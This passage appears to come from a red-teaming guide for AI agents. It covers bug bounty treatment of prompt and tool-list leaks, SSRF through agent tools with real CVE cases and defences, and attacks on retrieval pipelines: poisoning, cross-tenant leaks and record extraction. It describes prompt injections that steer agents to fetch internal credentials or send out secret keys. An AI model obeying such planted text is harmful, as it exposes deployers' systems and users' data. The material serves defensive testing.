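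Google has since replaced that programme with one dedicated to AI products, which Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that it covers attacks that change a victim's account or leak sensitive information without the user's approval. Neither the announcement nor SecurityWeek mentions prompt extraction, but a leaked prompt with nothing sensitive in it would probably earn nothing under the old rules or the new ones.

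Anthropic and OpenAI are less explicit. Under its May 2026 bounty policy, Anthropic rewards only weaknesses in its infrastructure and code, and excludes issues with model content and responses. The policy does not mention system prompts or tool lists. The exclusion would presumably cover a tool list obtained in conversation, but a configuration file exposed on an Anthropic server might well qualify for a reward.

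OpenAI has at least two sets of rules that could apply. According to OpenAI, its security programme as of July 2024 excluded the content of prompts and responses unless the tester could also show a directly verifiable effect on security. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a separate safety programme that accepts vulnerabilities exposing its proprietary information (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI does not specify in the announcement whether a system prompt counts as proprietary, so a tester would have to ask.

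These rules are only moderately good evidence of what a red team should report. A bounty programme has to discourage people from sending many trivial reports, and prompt leaks are easy to produce. A red team works for one client and can reasonably report a harmless listing to explain how it chose its next step.

The bounty rules also concern the companies' own products. For an event in February and March 2026, Microsoft invited reports on Microsoft 365 Copilot but excluded weaknesses in insecurely designed agents that users had created. A company that builds its own agent on such a platform can't rely on the platform's bounty program for an assessment of what the agent reveals.

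### Three cases

The severity of a listing depends on what the attacker can do with it that they couldn't do before. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability p₀ when the attacker has no listing and p₁ when the attacker has one, and that each success costs the deployer L. The listing then adds

(p₁ − p₀) × L

to the expected loss from each attempt. Testers will rarely know these numbers, but the expression helps to separate cases that look alike in a transcript.

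**A documented public assistant.** A user asks a public chatbot what tools it has, and it answers that it can search the web and run code. The product's documentation lists both, so p₁ equals p₀ and the listing adds nothing. A tester could note the answer but shouldn't report it as a weakness. If the assistant also names a tool that appears nowhere in public, the tester should check that the tool exists before assessing the disclosure.

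**An internal agent with an undisclosed payments tool.** An employee asks a company's agent what it can do, and the list includes a tool for paying suppliers that only the finance team is supposed to use. All three premises may hold here: the tool isn't public, an attacker who knows about it can write a much more targeted message, and the company could easily have left it out of sessions with other staff.

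The severity of the listing depends mainly on what happens when someone tries to use the tool. If the payment system checks who is asking and refuses, the company has revealed little more than the tool's existence, and a low rating seems fair. If the agent pays with its own credentials for anyone who asks, the missing authorisation check is a severe weakness, which the listing only helped the tester find. The tester should record the listing and the unauthorised payment as separate findings, because fixing the first would not fix the second.

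In a hypothetical case, an agent can pay up to $10,000. A planted invoice gets it to pay a thief 1% of the time if the thief has to guess the agent's tools, and 3% if the thief has a list of them.

| | Success rate | Largest payment | Expected loss per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool revealed, no new limit | 3% | $10,000 | $300 |
| Tool hidden, no new limit | 1% | $10,000 | $100 |
| Tool revealed, $100 limit without approval | 3% | $100 | $3 |

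Hiding the tool is worthwhile because it removes two-thirds of the expected loss, but limiting unapproved payments removes 99% and keeps working after the list leaks. Hiding the tool from people who don't need it would matter more if the agent's job required large payments without approval.

OWASP describes an application whose system prompt includes the credentials for one of its tools. An attacker who extracts the prompt can use the credentials for other purposes. According to MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration*, developers often put credentials in poorly protected places because it is convenient.

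Revealing a credential is itself a breach. The attacker can use it directly with the service that accepts it, without having to persuade the agent to do anything, and so bypass any limits or approval steps built into the agent. Severity depends on what the credential opens, how long it stays valid and whether it works from outside the company's network. A key that can only read public weather data deserves a low rating even though it is technically a secret, while an administrator's password for a customer database deserves the highest.

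In a case like this, the attacker has used a password found in the system prompt to gain access to another system, so the deployer should not dismiss it because Microsoft says that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability. The deployer should revoke the password at once, check the service's logs for misuse and keep the replacement in a secret manager, a store that ordinary software can query but the model can't. Instructing the model not to reveal the password would still leave it in the prompt, where another attacker could extract it.

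## Server-side request forgery through agent tools

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means causing a server to send a request to a destination that the attacker should not be able to reach. Attackers often use it to obtain credentials. They can get one of an agent's tools to request credentials from inside the deployer's network, even if no prompt contains them. Any tool that sends requests can have this flaw, including tools that open web pages, convert online documents or call other companies' services.

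Attackers often target the metadata service, an internal address in Amazon, Microsoft and Google's clouds from which a machine can read its own settings and obtain access tokens. The service issues tokens without a password because the requests come from the machine itself. If a program on that machine fetches any address a user submits and returns the reply, an attacker can use it to obtain a token. In 2019 an attacker used SSRF to obtain a cloud credential belonging to the US bank Capital One, and the resulting breach affected about 106 million people.

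### Network position as a form of authority

Many internal systems grant access based on where a request comes from. A database may accept connections only from the company's own addresses, and an administration page may have no login because its developer assumed that only staff could reach it. A server inside the network therefore has access that outsiders lack, even if it holds no credentials. If a tool on that server sends requests to any address it is given, whoever chooses the address can use that access, much as whoever chose the file name could use the permissions of Hardy's compiler.

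In cross-site request forgery, which has a similar name, a hostile web page makes a visitor's browser send a request to a site where the visitor is logged in. The site accepts the request because it carries the visitor's session. In SSRF the server sends the request, and the attack doesn't require a user's browser or login.

Sending data out to an attacker also differs from SSRF, because the request goes to a machine the attacker already controls and the harm lies in the data it carries. One attack can involve both. Security databases also use the term SSRF more loosely than this section does. Tenable's *SSRFing the Web with the Help of Copilot Studio* includes requests to any "unexpected targets", and one of the cases below is officially recorded as SSRF even though the attacker redirected the server's requests to the attacker's own machines. A finding should therefore state where the request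 went and whether the attacker received the reply, because the SSRF label doesn't establish either.

### An employee and an internal page

If an employee asks the company's agent to summarise the internal travel policy, and the agent's server fetches the page over the internal network, this is not SSRF. The page is closed to the public, but the employee is entitled to read it and could have opened it in a browser.

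If a contractor with no right to the page makes the same request and gets the same summary, it is SSRF. Access to the page was restricted by the server's position in the network, and the agent did not check who was asking. It is also SSRF if the employee asks about a public website and text planted there makes the agent fetch the travel policy. The employee is entitled to read the policy, but the attacker who planted the text chose the destination. The harm may be small if only the employee sees the result, but the attacker has still made the server send the request.

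The network traffic could look identical each time, so a tester needs to know who chose the destination and what that person could reach without the agent.

### Who controlled the destination in public cases

Most public cases have a CVE number, which identifies a published vulnerability, and a CVSS score for severity from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical.

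In two of the best-known cases, the person building the agent controlled the request's destination. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building custom assistants, a builder could have an assistant send a web request whenever a user typed a certain phrase. Microsoft had blocked requests to the metadata service, but the block applied only to the address the builder entered, not the one the request finally reached. Builders could also change parts of the request that the metadata service used to reject forwarded traffic.

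Tenable's researchers obtained access tokens for the machine's identity, which could read the master keys of an internal database. Those keys gave the researchers read and write access. The database accepted connections only from Microsoft's infrastructure, but the assistant was part of that infrastructure, so the researchers could connect through it. They found no other customer's data immediately accessible, but customers shared the infrastructure, so damage to it could have affected many of them. According to The Hacker News' *Copilot Studio Vulnerability* (2024), Microsoft fixed the flaw without any action by customers.

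OpenAI made a simpler mistake in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users tailor to a purpose. A feature called Actions let builders connect a custom GPT to outside services, but OpenAI did not properly validate the addresses they supplied. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT Vulnerability Exposed Underlying Cloud Infrastructure* reports that Jacob Krut, a security engineer, found a way to obtain a token from the metadata service of the Azure cloud that ran the feature. The token could have given access to OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, though it is unclear how much.

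In other cases, the caller could choose where the tool sent its requests. The mcp-atlassian server, which had more than 4 million downloads, connects agents to Atlassian's workplace products Jira and Confluence. It took the address of the Atlassian site from the incoming request without checking it. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* explains that the server also accepted connections from the whole local network by default and required no authentication, so anyone on that network could redirect its requests to their own machine. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes how the discoverers combined this with a separate file-writing flaw to run code on the victim's computer.

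The MCP tool affected by CVE-2026-81093 returned the structure of a web page. It checked that the caller's URL was well formed, but not where the URL led. According to *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, any caller could read pages that only the host machine could reach, including pages containing cloud credentials.

Content that the agent reads can also influence where it sends requests. The mcp-webresearch server gives an agent a browser, and its page-visiting tool checked each address's protocol but did not block internal addresses. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056)* (2026) describes how a prompt injection could lead the model to request a page from an internal service, which would bring the page's contents, possibly including credentials, into the model's context. An outsider who planted the injection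 would still need a way to get those contents out of the conversation. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-5276* (2025) records a similar weakness a year earlier in mcp-markdownify-server, which converts web pages for a model to read.

| System | Who could choose the destination | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio (CVE-2024-38206) | The assistant's builder | 8.5; Microsoft rated it Critical | Microsoft changed its hosted service |
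| ChatGPT custom GPT Actions | The custom GPT's builder | OpenAI rated it high | OpenAI patched its hosted service |
| mcp-atlassian (CVE-2026-27826) | A caller on the local network | 8.2 | Version 0.17.0 added an allowlist of domains |
| Page-structure tool (CVE-2026-81093) | Any caller of the server | 8.7 or 8.6, depending on the CVSS version | Version 0.9.12 removed the tool |
| mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056) | Anyone whose text the agent reads | 8.2 | CraftedSignal names no fixed version |

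The scores are similar even though the attackers needed very different access. An attacker needed an account to target Copilot Studio and a place on the right network to target mcp-atlassian, but mcp-webresearch might read a hostile page that a stranger had published anywhere. For deployers deciding which to fix first, the second column is more useful than the third.

A request's destination can also come from untrusted data used to set up a login. This happened in the mcp-security component of Spring AI, a framework for building AI applications in Java. CraftedSignal's *Spring AI MCP Security Unvalidated URL Fetching (SSRF)* (2026) reports that versions before 0.1.9 processed addresses from this data without verifying them when automatic client registration was on. A red team that tests only the tools in an agent's list would miss this weakness because it is in the login code.

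### An ordinary web flaw, or something new?

Bishop Fox calls SSRF in MCP servers one of the "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". On this view, developers forgot a check that web programmers have known about for years and should add it to the code that sends the request.

The cases above mostly support this. In Copilot Studio and ChatGPT, builders typed the destinations into a settings page, and the same flaw could have occurred in a product with no language model. The mcp-atlassian flaw was in general code for handling web requests, outside any tool. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) provides further support. The researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin reported SSRF to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and all five fixed it.

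Mohiuddin had predicted in May that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake, and sees the five reports as confirmation that the problem is structural. They show that the mistake is widespread, but one researcher looking for a particular flaw will tend to find it. JPMorgan's case also suggests that the mistake is avoidable. Mohiuddin reports that one of the bank's two fetching tools checked domains against an allowlist while the other fetched any address, and that the bank had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller.

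*OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026), a post on a security blog, argues instead that the risk changes when a model chooses the destination, because an attacker no longer has to find the vulnerable server or write a request to it. The attacker only needs to get text in front of an agent that can use the server. Strangers may then be able to attack a machine with no public address, and requiring callers to log in does not help, because the agent is a legitimate caller.

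In *ToFu*, Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues (2026) showed in experiments on six popular agent frameworks that an attacker who controls text given to the model can dictate a tool call's exact arguments. They conclude that tools must treat arguments written by a model as untrusted, even when those arguments fit the schema.

However, steering a model to a flaw can be difficult. Ananto and colleagues also ran VIPER-MCP, a published system that looks for suspicious paths through a server's code and then has an agent try to reach the suspected flaws through ordinary prompts. It flagged code in 48 servers for SSRF or one of two other kinds of flaw, but its agent confirmed an exploit in only 11. Some of the other 37 may have been false alarms rather than flaws the agent failed to reach.

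The same disagreement arose over Microsoft's MarkItDown server, which converts documents into plain text for models. The security company BlueRock found that the server would fetch any address, including the metadata service's. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* quotes Microsoft's reply that there was no significant risk to customers because a user would have to misuse the feature deliberately. That is reasonable if the user picks every address and runs the server alone on a laptop, but not if the agent picks addresses after reading a stranger's document, because an attack then requires no deliberate misuse by the user.

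The first view seems right about the remedy, and the second about who can attack. A sound check in mcp-webresearch would block every request to the metadata service, whatever the model had read. Training has not stopped prompt injection that reliably. But a developer who thinks of SSRF only as a web flaw may skip the check on a server that strangers can't contact directly.

If the agent's job includes reading internal pages, such as the travel policy, a network check has to allow them, and it can't distinguish the employee's own request from one that a planted instruction produced. The deployer has to deal with this remaining tool-call abuse through the user's permissions and limits on what the agent may do next.

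### How common the flaw is

Published figures range from under 3% of servers to more than a third, largely because the studies counted different things.

Ananto and colleagues reported 253 verified flaws in 343 tools on 118 MCP servers, a finding that has been widely repeated. They started with 13,875 records in a public collection and kept Python or JavaScript projects with at least ten GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity. Many of those would not build or needed outside accounts. That left 273 working servers containing 3,405 tools, though the team could not run all of them.

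The program ToFu reads a tool's description to work out what each argument represents, such as a file path or a web address. It then spends 60 seconds sending the tool inputs that fit the schema but break a security rule for that kind of argument. When it can observe the running code, it records which files the tool opened and which destinations it contacted. A language model helps choose the rules, but fixed code checks whether the tool broke one. The program produced 508 candidate flaws, and manual review removed 103 that were not vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates.

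Only seven of the remaining 253 flaws were SSRF. The largest groups were 115 cases of reflected output (returning hostile input unaltered), 64 of access to files outside the permitted folder and 58 of forged log entries. At most seven servers, or 2.6% of the sample, had an SSRF flaw. The true share could be higher because the sample lacks servers that need outside accounts, which are likely to send many requests.

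BlueRock ran the scan that reportedly found 36.7% of servers exposed. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* reports that the scan covered more than 7,000 public servers in early 2026 and that this share was "potentially vulnerable". Petri describes the shared behaviour as unbounded network fetching, meaning that a tool will request any address it receives. Neither source describes a test showing that each server could reach something internal. A server that fetches any address but runs on an isolated machine with no credentials could count towards the 36.7% and give an attacker nothing. Bishop Fox omits this caveat from the heading of its account, "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers".

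In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet, tested 414 of them and flagged 29 (7%) for SSRF. For tools that accept an address, the test looked for cloud metadata in the reply or a response more than five seconds slower than a comparison request. One server took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. A delay is weaker evidence than returned data or a record of the request on a server the tester controls. Padilla also flagged far more servers in total than the 68 vulnerabilities of all kinds that were worth reporting to maintainers, so some of the 29 may not have been confirmed on review.

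| Study | Sample | What counted | SSRF result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 working open-source servers | A flaw that a program triggered and a person reviewed | 7 of 253 flaws |
| Padilla | 414 servers on the public internet | Returned metadata or a long delay | 29 servers (7%) |
| BlueRock, as later accounts describe it | More than 7,000 public servers | Potential vulnerability | 36.7% of servers |

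"Exposed" can also simply mean that a server is reachable. Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026) counted 12,520 internet-accessible MCP services in late April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. The counts cover services that responded, whether or not they had a flaw.

Broader surveys give little reason to think SSRF is the most common flaw. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) validated 24 MCP flaws from 119 CVE records, and most involved running commands or code, or reaching files outside a permitted folder. But its snapshot dates from February 2026, before several of the SSRF cases above. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study of 1,899 open-source servers in which 7.2% had general vulnerabilities, and another that found 833 vulnerable servers across 67,057 registry entries.

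Automated scan results are a poor guide unless someone checks them. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) cites a July study in which existing scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, but the researchers judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner put 63% of servers in its lowest risk band. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser, reports that only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities an AI system identified in a sweep of more than 19,000 code repositories were exploitable.

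These figures suggest that servers that will fetch any address are common, while SSRF has been demonstrated on a few per cent of the servers tested. Neither average is much use to a deployer. A red team can test directly whether the deployer's own fetching tool can reach the metadata service.

### Checking the final destination

The most direct defence is for the tool to refuse requests to internal destinations. Checking the web address alone is not enough, because the name in it may translate to an internal numerical address, and the site may redirect the request elsewhere. To check reliably, the tool translates the name, rejects the request if the result is internal, and otherwise connects to that same numerical address without looking the name up again. It repeats the check for every redirect.

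*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) recommends checking the address when the tool connects, because a hostname can resolve to a different address just after the tool has approved it. The document is an individual proposal to an internet standards body and expired on 3 December 2026. Its author appears to be the same Mohiuddin who reported the five flaws. Syed says MCP has no binding security requirements, whereas CraftedSignal describes the protocol's SSRF protections as mandatory. Whichever is right, the server's developer has to implement the protections.

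Developers who know about SSRF still get the address check wrong. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) records an SSRF flaw, published on 2 December, in the functions that mcp-fetch-server used to validate addresses. The flaw scored 9.2, higher than any case in the table of incidents, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. The MCP Registry, which lists servers for clients to find, had a list of forbidden addresses that omitted some kinds of internal address in IPv6, the newer internet addressing system. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44430* (2026), that flaw scored 6.3, and version 1.7.7 fixed it. Copilot Studio was also vulnerable despite having protection. A deployer should therefore test the check after each update and assume that it will sometimes fail.

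### Allowlists

An allowlist limits a tool to listed destinations. It avoids the main weakness of a blocklist, which is that the developer has to think of every dangerous address in advance. Allowlists suit tools with a narrow purpose. The Atlassian connector needs to reach only the company's Atlassian sites, and Weaviate fixed its flaw by restricting one module to Google's service addresses.

A research agent that has to read the open web can't be limited to a short allowlist. Allowlists also need the same care with redirects, since a permitted site may redirect a request to a forbidden one. A list protects only the tools that use it, as JPMorgan's unprotected second tool shows. Enforcing the list in a gateway that all requests must pass through would avoid that kind of omission.

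### Isolating the component that fetches

A deployer can run the fetching tool in a separate container or network segment with no route to internal systems. Bishop Fox points out that SSRF then gives the attacker nothing useful, even if the address check fails. Syed also says the operating system or container should restrict outgoing traffic independently of the application. Isolation is the most dependable of these defences for a tool that needs only the public web, because it doesn't depend on interpreting addresses correctly.

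Isolating a tool from the internal network works only if the deployer has closed every internal route. Tenable's researchers found that Copilot Studio could reach other machines on its local network without restriction. Default settings can also leave a sensitive service exposed, as they did with the retrieval service in LibreChat, an open-source chat application. Internal isolation doesn't restrict external requests, so a tool with no internal access can still send the user's data to an attacker.

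### Hardened metadata services and weak identities

Cloud companies have made the metadata service harder to misuse. Amazon's newer version requires a program to get a session token with one kind of request before it can read data with another, which a tool that only opens URLs normally can't do. Petri reports that most Amazon machines still relied on the older version, so deployers should check which version theirs accept. Microsoft's version requires a specific header on each request and rejects requests that appear to have been forwarded.

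Both measures depend on the attacker controlling little more than the request's address. Microsoft's safeguard failed in Copilot Studio, where builders could also control other parts of the request. Hardening the metadata service also does not protect an internal database or an administration page.

The last defence is to limit what a stolen token can access. *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* argues that a server which only converts documents needs no cloud identity, so the metadata service would have no token to return. The Copilot Studio attack would have mattered much less if the machine's identity had not been able to read the database's master keys. When a tool does need an identity, deployers should limit it to the records and actions the tool uses. These limits do not protect internal systems that accept requests without an identity.

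It seems best to give an agent that reads both the public web and internal pages a separate tool for each. The public tool can run in isolation with no cloud identity, so a planted address can't reach internal systems. The internal tool can have a short allowlist and act with the permissions of the employee who is asking. Bishop Fox warns against forwarding the employee's token to other services and prefers exchanging it for a narrower one that only the destination accepts. The contractor would then be refused the travel policy. A planted instruction could still make the internal tool fetch a page the employee is allowed to read, so the deployer would also have to control where the agent can send what it has read.

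## Attacks on retrieval pipelines

An attacker can misuse a retrieval pipeline without getting past any network defence, by planting a document or asking questions. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 works partly by the property an attack violates: integrity, availability or confidentiality.

Poisoning means planting content for the system to retrieve. It violates integrity because the answers no longer rest on the content the owner intended the system to use. It can also violate availability if the planted text makes the system refuse to answer. Broken isolation and extraction both violate confidentiality. When isolation breaks, a single answer can contain a record the user had no right to see. In extraction, every answer may be permitted on its own, and the harm comes from combining them.

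| Stage | What a red team tests | Property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Loading and indexing | Whether outsiders, users or agents can reach the loader or the index service directly | Integrity and confidentiality |
| Retrieval and answering | Whether the system retrieves a planted document, then obeys or believes it | Integrity, sometimes availability |
| Retrieval | Whether one customer's question returns another's document | Confidentiality of single records |
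| Answers over time | Whether someone can rebuild the store from many ordinary answers | Confidentiality of the collection |

### The loader and the index service

At the loading stage, a red team should list everyone who can write to each source. It should also compare the text the loader extracts from a file with what a person sees on the page, because the two can differ, as in David C's example of the CV with hidden text.

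Red teams can next check who can reach the services behind the pipeline. The chat application LibreChat has a feature called Actions that lets users connect their agents to other services. According to NIST's *CVE-2025-69222 Detail*, published in January 2026, LibreChat did not restrict those services by default, and its standard installation included an internal retrieval service. Agents could therefore reach that service through server-side request forgery (SSRF). An attacker needed only an ordinary account. SBA Research's *LibreChat Server-Side Request Forgery (CVE-2025-69222)*, the finders' advisory, scores the flaw at 9.1. It recommends updating to version 0.8.2-rc2 or later and restricting agents to a list of allowed domains.

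The text of NIST's record names 0.8.1-rc2 as both the vulnerable version and the fixed one, although its links lead to 0.8.2-rc2. The mistake may come from an earlier flaw in the same feature, which LibreChat fixed in 0.8.1-rc2, according to CVELogic's *LibreChat is Vulnerable to Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF) in Actions Capability* (2025). A deployer who trusted the text could have stayed on a vulnerable version.

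The retrieval service's authentication was also weak. SBA Research's *LibreChat RAG API Authentication Bypass (CVE-2025-41258)* explains that LibreChat used the same secret for user sessions and the retrieval service. The advisory lists a fixed version but also says the finders know of no fix, so deployers would have to test their own installations.

The first fix for the Actions flaw was incomplete because LibreChat checked the names of destinations but not the IP addresses they resolved to. The retrieval service stayed reachable until version 0.8.3-rc1 (OSV's *CVE-2026-31945*, 2026). In June, OSV's *CVE-2026-54033* (2026) recorded another SSRF flaw in a setting that let users choose their model provider's address. LibreChat's *Actions Object Structure* now describes a safer default that blocks internal destinations unless the deployer allows them but leaves external domains open. A retest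 after a fix should therefore cover every feature that can send a request.

An attacker may also reach the index without using an agent. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, calls misconfigured access to vector databases an overlooked risk, since weak authentication can expose stored passages to unauthorised users. Reading the database directly avoids every check on the system's answers, and an attacker who can write to it can poison the system without access to any of its sources.

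### Getting a planted document retrieved

A planted document does nothing until the system retrieves it for somebody's question, and it must then change the answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) treats these as joint requirements for an attack. The success rate is therefore a product:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(obeyed or believed, once retrieved).

Testers should measure the two factors separately because they have different remedies.

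*TRIS* (2026) credits Zou and colleagues' PoisonedRAG (2025) with the first systematic demonstration of this kind of poisoning. Planting five passages per question gave a success rate above 90%, but the attacker knew the question in advance. Many later tests of indirect prompt injection did not measure whether the hostile text would be retrieved, because they arranged for the model to see it.

In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured how often planted documents are retrieved. They used 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents, and took 100 questions from each. For each question, they planted one document and checked whether it appeared among the top five results. Ordinary hostile text never did, but text optimised for retrieval appeared nearly every time on most collections and usually more than 80% of the time on the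 hardest ones.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. The attack's success depended on how closely the genuine documents matched the question, because a planted document has to score higher than the fifth-best genuine one. In a large collection of web passages, the fifth-best genuine document had an average similarity to the question of 0.75 when the attack succeeded and as much as 0.82 when it failed. A red team should therefore include questions on which the store holds little, since those are probably the easiest to poison.

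In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 13 poisoning attacks worked well on standard question sets but much less well on expanded versions, and competition may also explain this drop.

The attacker in Chang and colleagues' study had to know the question and have access to a suitable embedding model. Text optimised for one small open model reached the top five only 10% of the time when the system used OpenAI's model. Outsiders may not know which model a deployer uses, so the near-perfect rates are best read as a worst case.

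### Obeyed or believed

A planted document can contain an instruction for the model to follow or a false statement for it to use as fact. Chang and colleagues mostly tested instructions. A single document, once retrieved, made most of the 11 models they tested give the attacker's chosen answer. In a separate test, one poisoned email led agents running on GPT-4o to send out secret login keys in up to 80% of trials.

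Those models are now old, and developers report much lower injection success rates for recent ones, so models probably follow injected instructions less often today. There is less reason to think retrieval has become safer, because it depends on the embedding model, and Chang and colleagues found that larger and newer embedding models were no more resistant.

Planted false statements are harder to defend against than planted instructions. For example, an attacker might add a page to a company's supplier directory that gives a new bank account number for a real supplier. Training a model to ignore instructions in documents does not help, because the page contains none and the model is supposed to rely on the directory. A red team that plants only instructions will miss this attack. To test for it, the team needs to plant false statements and agree with the deployer beforehand on which source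 should take precedence when two conflict.

If an agent saves notes, a poisoned note can affect later sessions. Testers should therefore end the session, start a new one and check whether the effect persists.

Research on defences has concentrated on the later stages of the pipeline. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 42 of the 64 attack papers describe attacks that start by planting content before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence papers describe defences that start by protecting the store or tracing bad answers back to it. Many of the other defences filter retrieved passages, assuming that poisoned text looks unusual or disagrees with the majority. Fluent poisoned text that fits the collection weakens that assumption, and few researchers have tested their defences against an attacker who knows about them.

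One of the exceptions, RobustRAG, processes each passage separately and combines the results. Whatever an attacker writes in a limited number of passages, it can guarantee a correct answer to 69–71% of questions on a multiple-choice test, but only 31–38% on a related test. The guarantee requires genuine evidence to outweigh the planted evidence. Many questions inside a company have only one correct document, so correct passages may not outnumber planted ones. For these questions, it seems better to control who can write to the source and to record where each passage came from, so that staff can trace and remove a bad one.

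### One customer's question, another's documents

Companies often serve several customers or departments, called tenants, from one store. Retrieval ranks documents by relevance, which has nothing to do with who may read them. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing condition into the definition of a safe result. For a user u with a question q, the system should return only

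{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit},

where D is the shared store, θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy.

The test used 300 documents divided equally among invented finance, engineering and legal tenants, with some overlap in topics. Users of one tenant asked 300 questions aimed at another's documents. The access check reduced the share of questions that returned at least one forbidden passage from 98–100% to zero. It also stopped all 90 prompt-injection attempts, because the model never received the forbidden documents. The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search.

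The 98–100% figure comes from requests for another tenant's documents in a store with no access check. Leaks were almost certain in that setup, so the figure is not an estimate of how many products leak. The zero figure depends on the login system identifying the tenant correctly, every document carrying the right owner's label, and the database applying the filter faithfully. A red team should test these assumptions in a real deployment. It can place a harmless document with a unique phrase in one tenant's account and search for the phrase from another's.

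In Arceo and Narsing's tests, a check that the user's application requested worked as well as one that the server enforced. But an attacker who controls the application can skip a check that the application has to request, so testers should send requests directly to the server as well as through the official application.

Removing forbidden documents after the search is safe but can make a retrieval system useless. One system that did this found every relevant passage the user was allowed to see in a store of 100 passages, but only 0.2% of them in a store of 50,000, because other tenants' passages had filled the shortlist. Applying the filter during the search avoids this. Testers should check that permitted users still get good answers, because deployers will be tempted to loosen a filter that stops search from working.

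Permissions also change, and a retrieval pipeline may keep using the old ones. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, attribute stale data and leaks between tenants to using a specialised vector database as the only data layer. They keep documents, permissions and embeddings in one conventional database, which eliminated leaks between tenants in their benchmark of 50,000 documents and left no period when the three were out of sync. A tester can look for such a period by revoking a user's access and immediately repeating a question that previously returned the restricted content. The tester should also repeat the question in a conversation that was already open, because passages retrieved earlier may remain in its history.

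Deployers can also give each customer a separate store. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of MCP security, recommends considering this option. Separate stores cost more, but they prevent a faulty filter from mixing up two customers' documents. The extra cost is probably worth it for a deployer with a few customers whose records are very sensitive.

### Rebuilding the store from ordinary answers

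Extraction attacks stay within the user's permissions. Early attacks on retrieval systems often told the model to repeat the passages it had retrieved. Later ones, such as IKEA in 2025, used harmless-looking questions. ToolSiphon, published in August 2026, applies the idea to agents. There, the attacker cannot search directly, and the agent decides which tool to call and what query to send.

In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ToolSiphon on retrieval, database and search-engine tools. They took 200 records from each of six datasets, including medical consultations, marketing emails and Chinese statutes. The agent had ten tools, one of which was the target. The attacker could ask 200 questions and see only the final answers, not the agent's instructions, tool calls or raw results.

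| Attacker's knowledge of the agent's other tools | ToolSiphon | Best adapted earlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Rough descriptions | 74.3% of records | 47.0% |
| None | 66.3% of records | 42.2% |

A language model judged whether each record had been recovered with its core information intact. In a check against human experts, it accepted 98.3% of the true recoveries and 2.4% of the failures, so its errors can't explain much of the result.

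The difference between the two rates, 8 percentage points, measures part of the value of capability listing. An attacker who knows what the other tools do can aim questions more precisely at the target. The difference doesn't measure the full value because both attackers already knew roughly what the target tool did, and neither knew any tool's exact name or parameters. A listing would help an attacker more if they didn't know that the valuable tool existed.

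Hiding the tool list leaves most of the risk in place. The attacker who had to guess still recovered about 89% as many records as the one who had the list. Zang and colleagues generated plausible competing tools from the target's public description, and these worked nearly as well as the real descriptions. Hiding the list also doesn't stop the agent from revealing records in its answers.

These tests favoured the attacker by allowing one question for every record. When the store grew to 1,000 records and the limit stayed at 200 questions, the attacker recovered a smaller share. ToolSiphon also did much worse when other tools had the same function as the target but held different records, because the attacker could no longer tell which source an answer came from.

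### When extraction is an attack

Extraction is a distinct problem only when the owner wants people to use the records but not take the whole collection. Zang and colleagues give the example of proprietary research reports behind a stock-analysis agent, which a customer could use to build a competing service. Someone who copies a company's published product manuals through its support agent gets only what was already public. If the store holds other people's medical records, the first unauthorised answer is already a breach, even without a pattern of extraction.

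To test whether an extractor is just a very active customer, Zang and colleagues put ordinary medical questions to the agent. Two hundred expert-level exam questions recovered 41% of the records and 1,000 recovered 53%, while 200 questions from ToolSiphon recovered 82%. The difference was larger on a stricter score that penalises missing, duplicated and irrelevant text, where the 200 exam questions scored 29% and ToolSiphon scored 84%.

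Extraction is more efficient than ordinary use, but the objection has some force, because a heavy user with honest questions also saw about half the collection and a single answer doesn't distinguish the two. The survey by Xu and colleagues addresses this by defining protected knowledge as content that the system may use to support an answer but that a policy forbids it to reveal beyond a certain limit. A red team needs the deployer to set that limit before the test, for example that no customer account should be able to reproduce more than a tenth of the reports. Without a limit, a tester can report how much was extracted but has no basis for calling it a weakness.

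### What the controls can do

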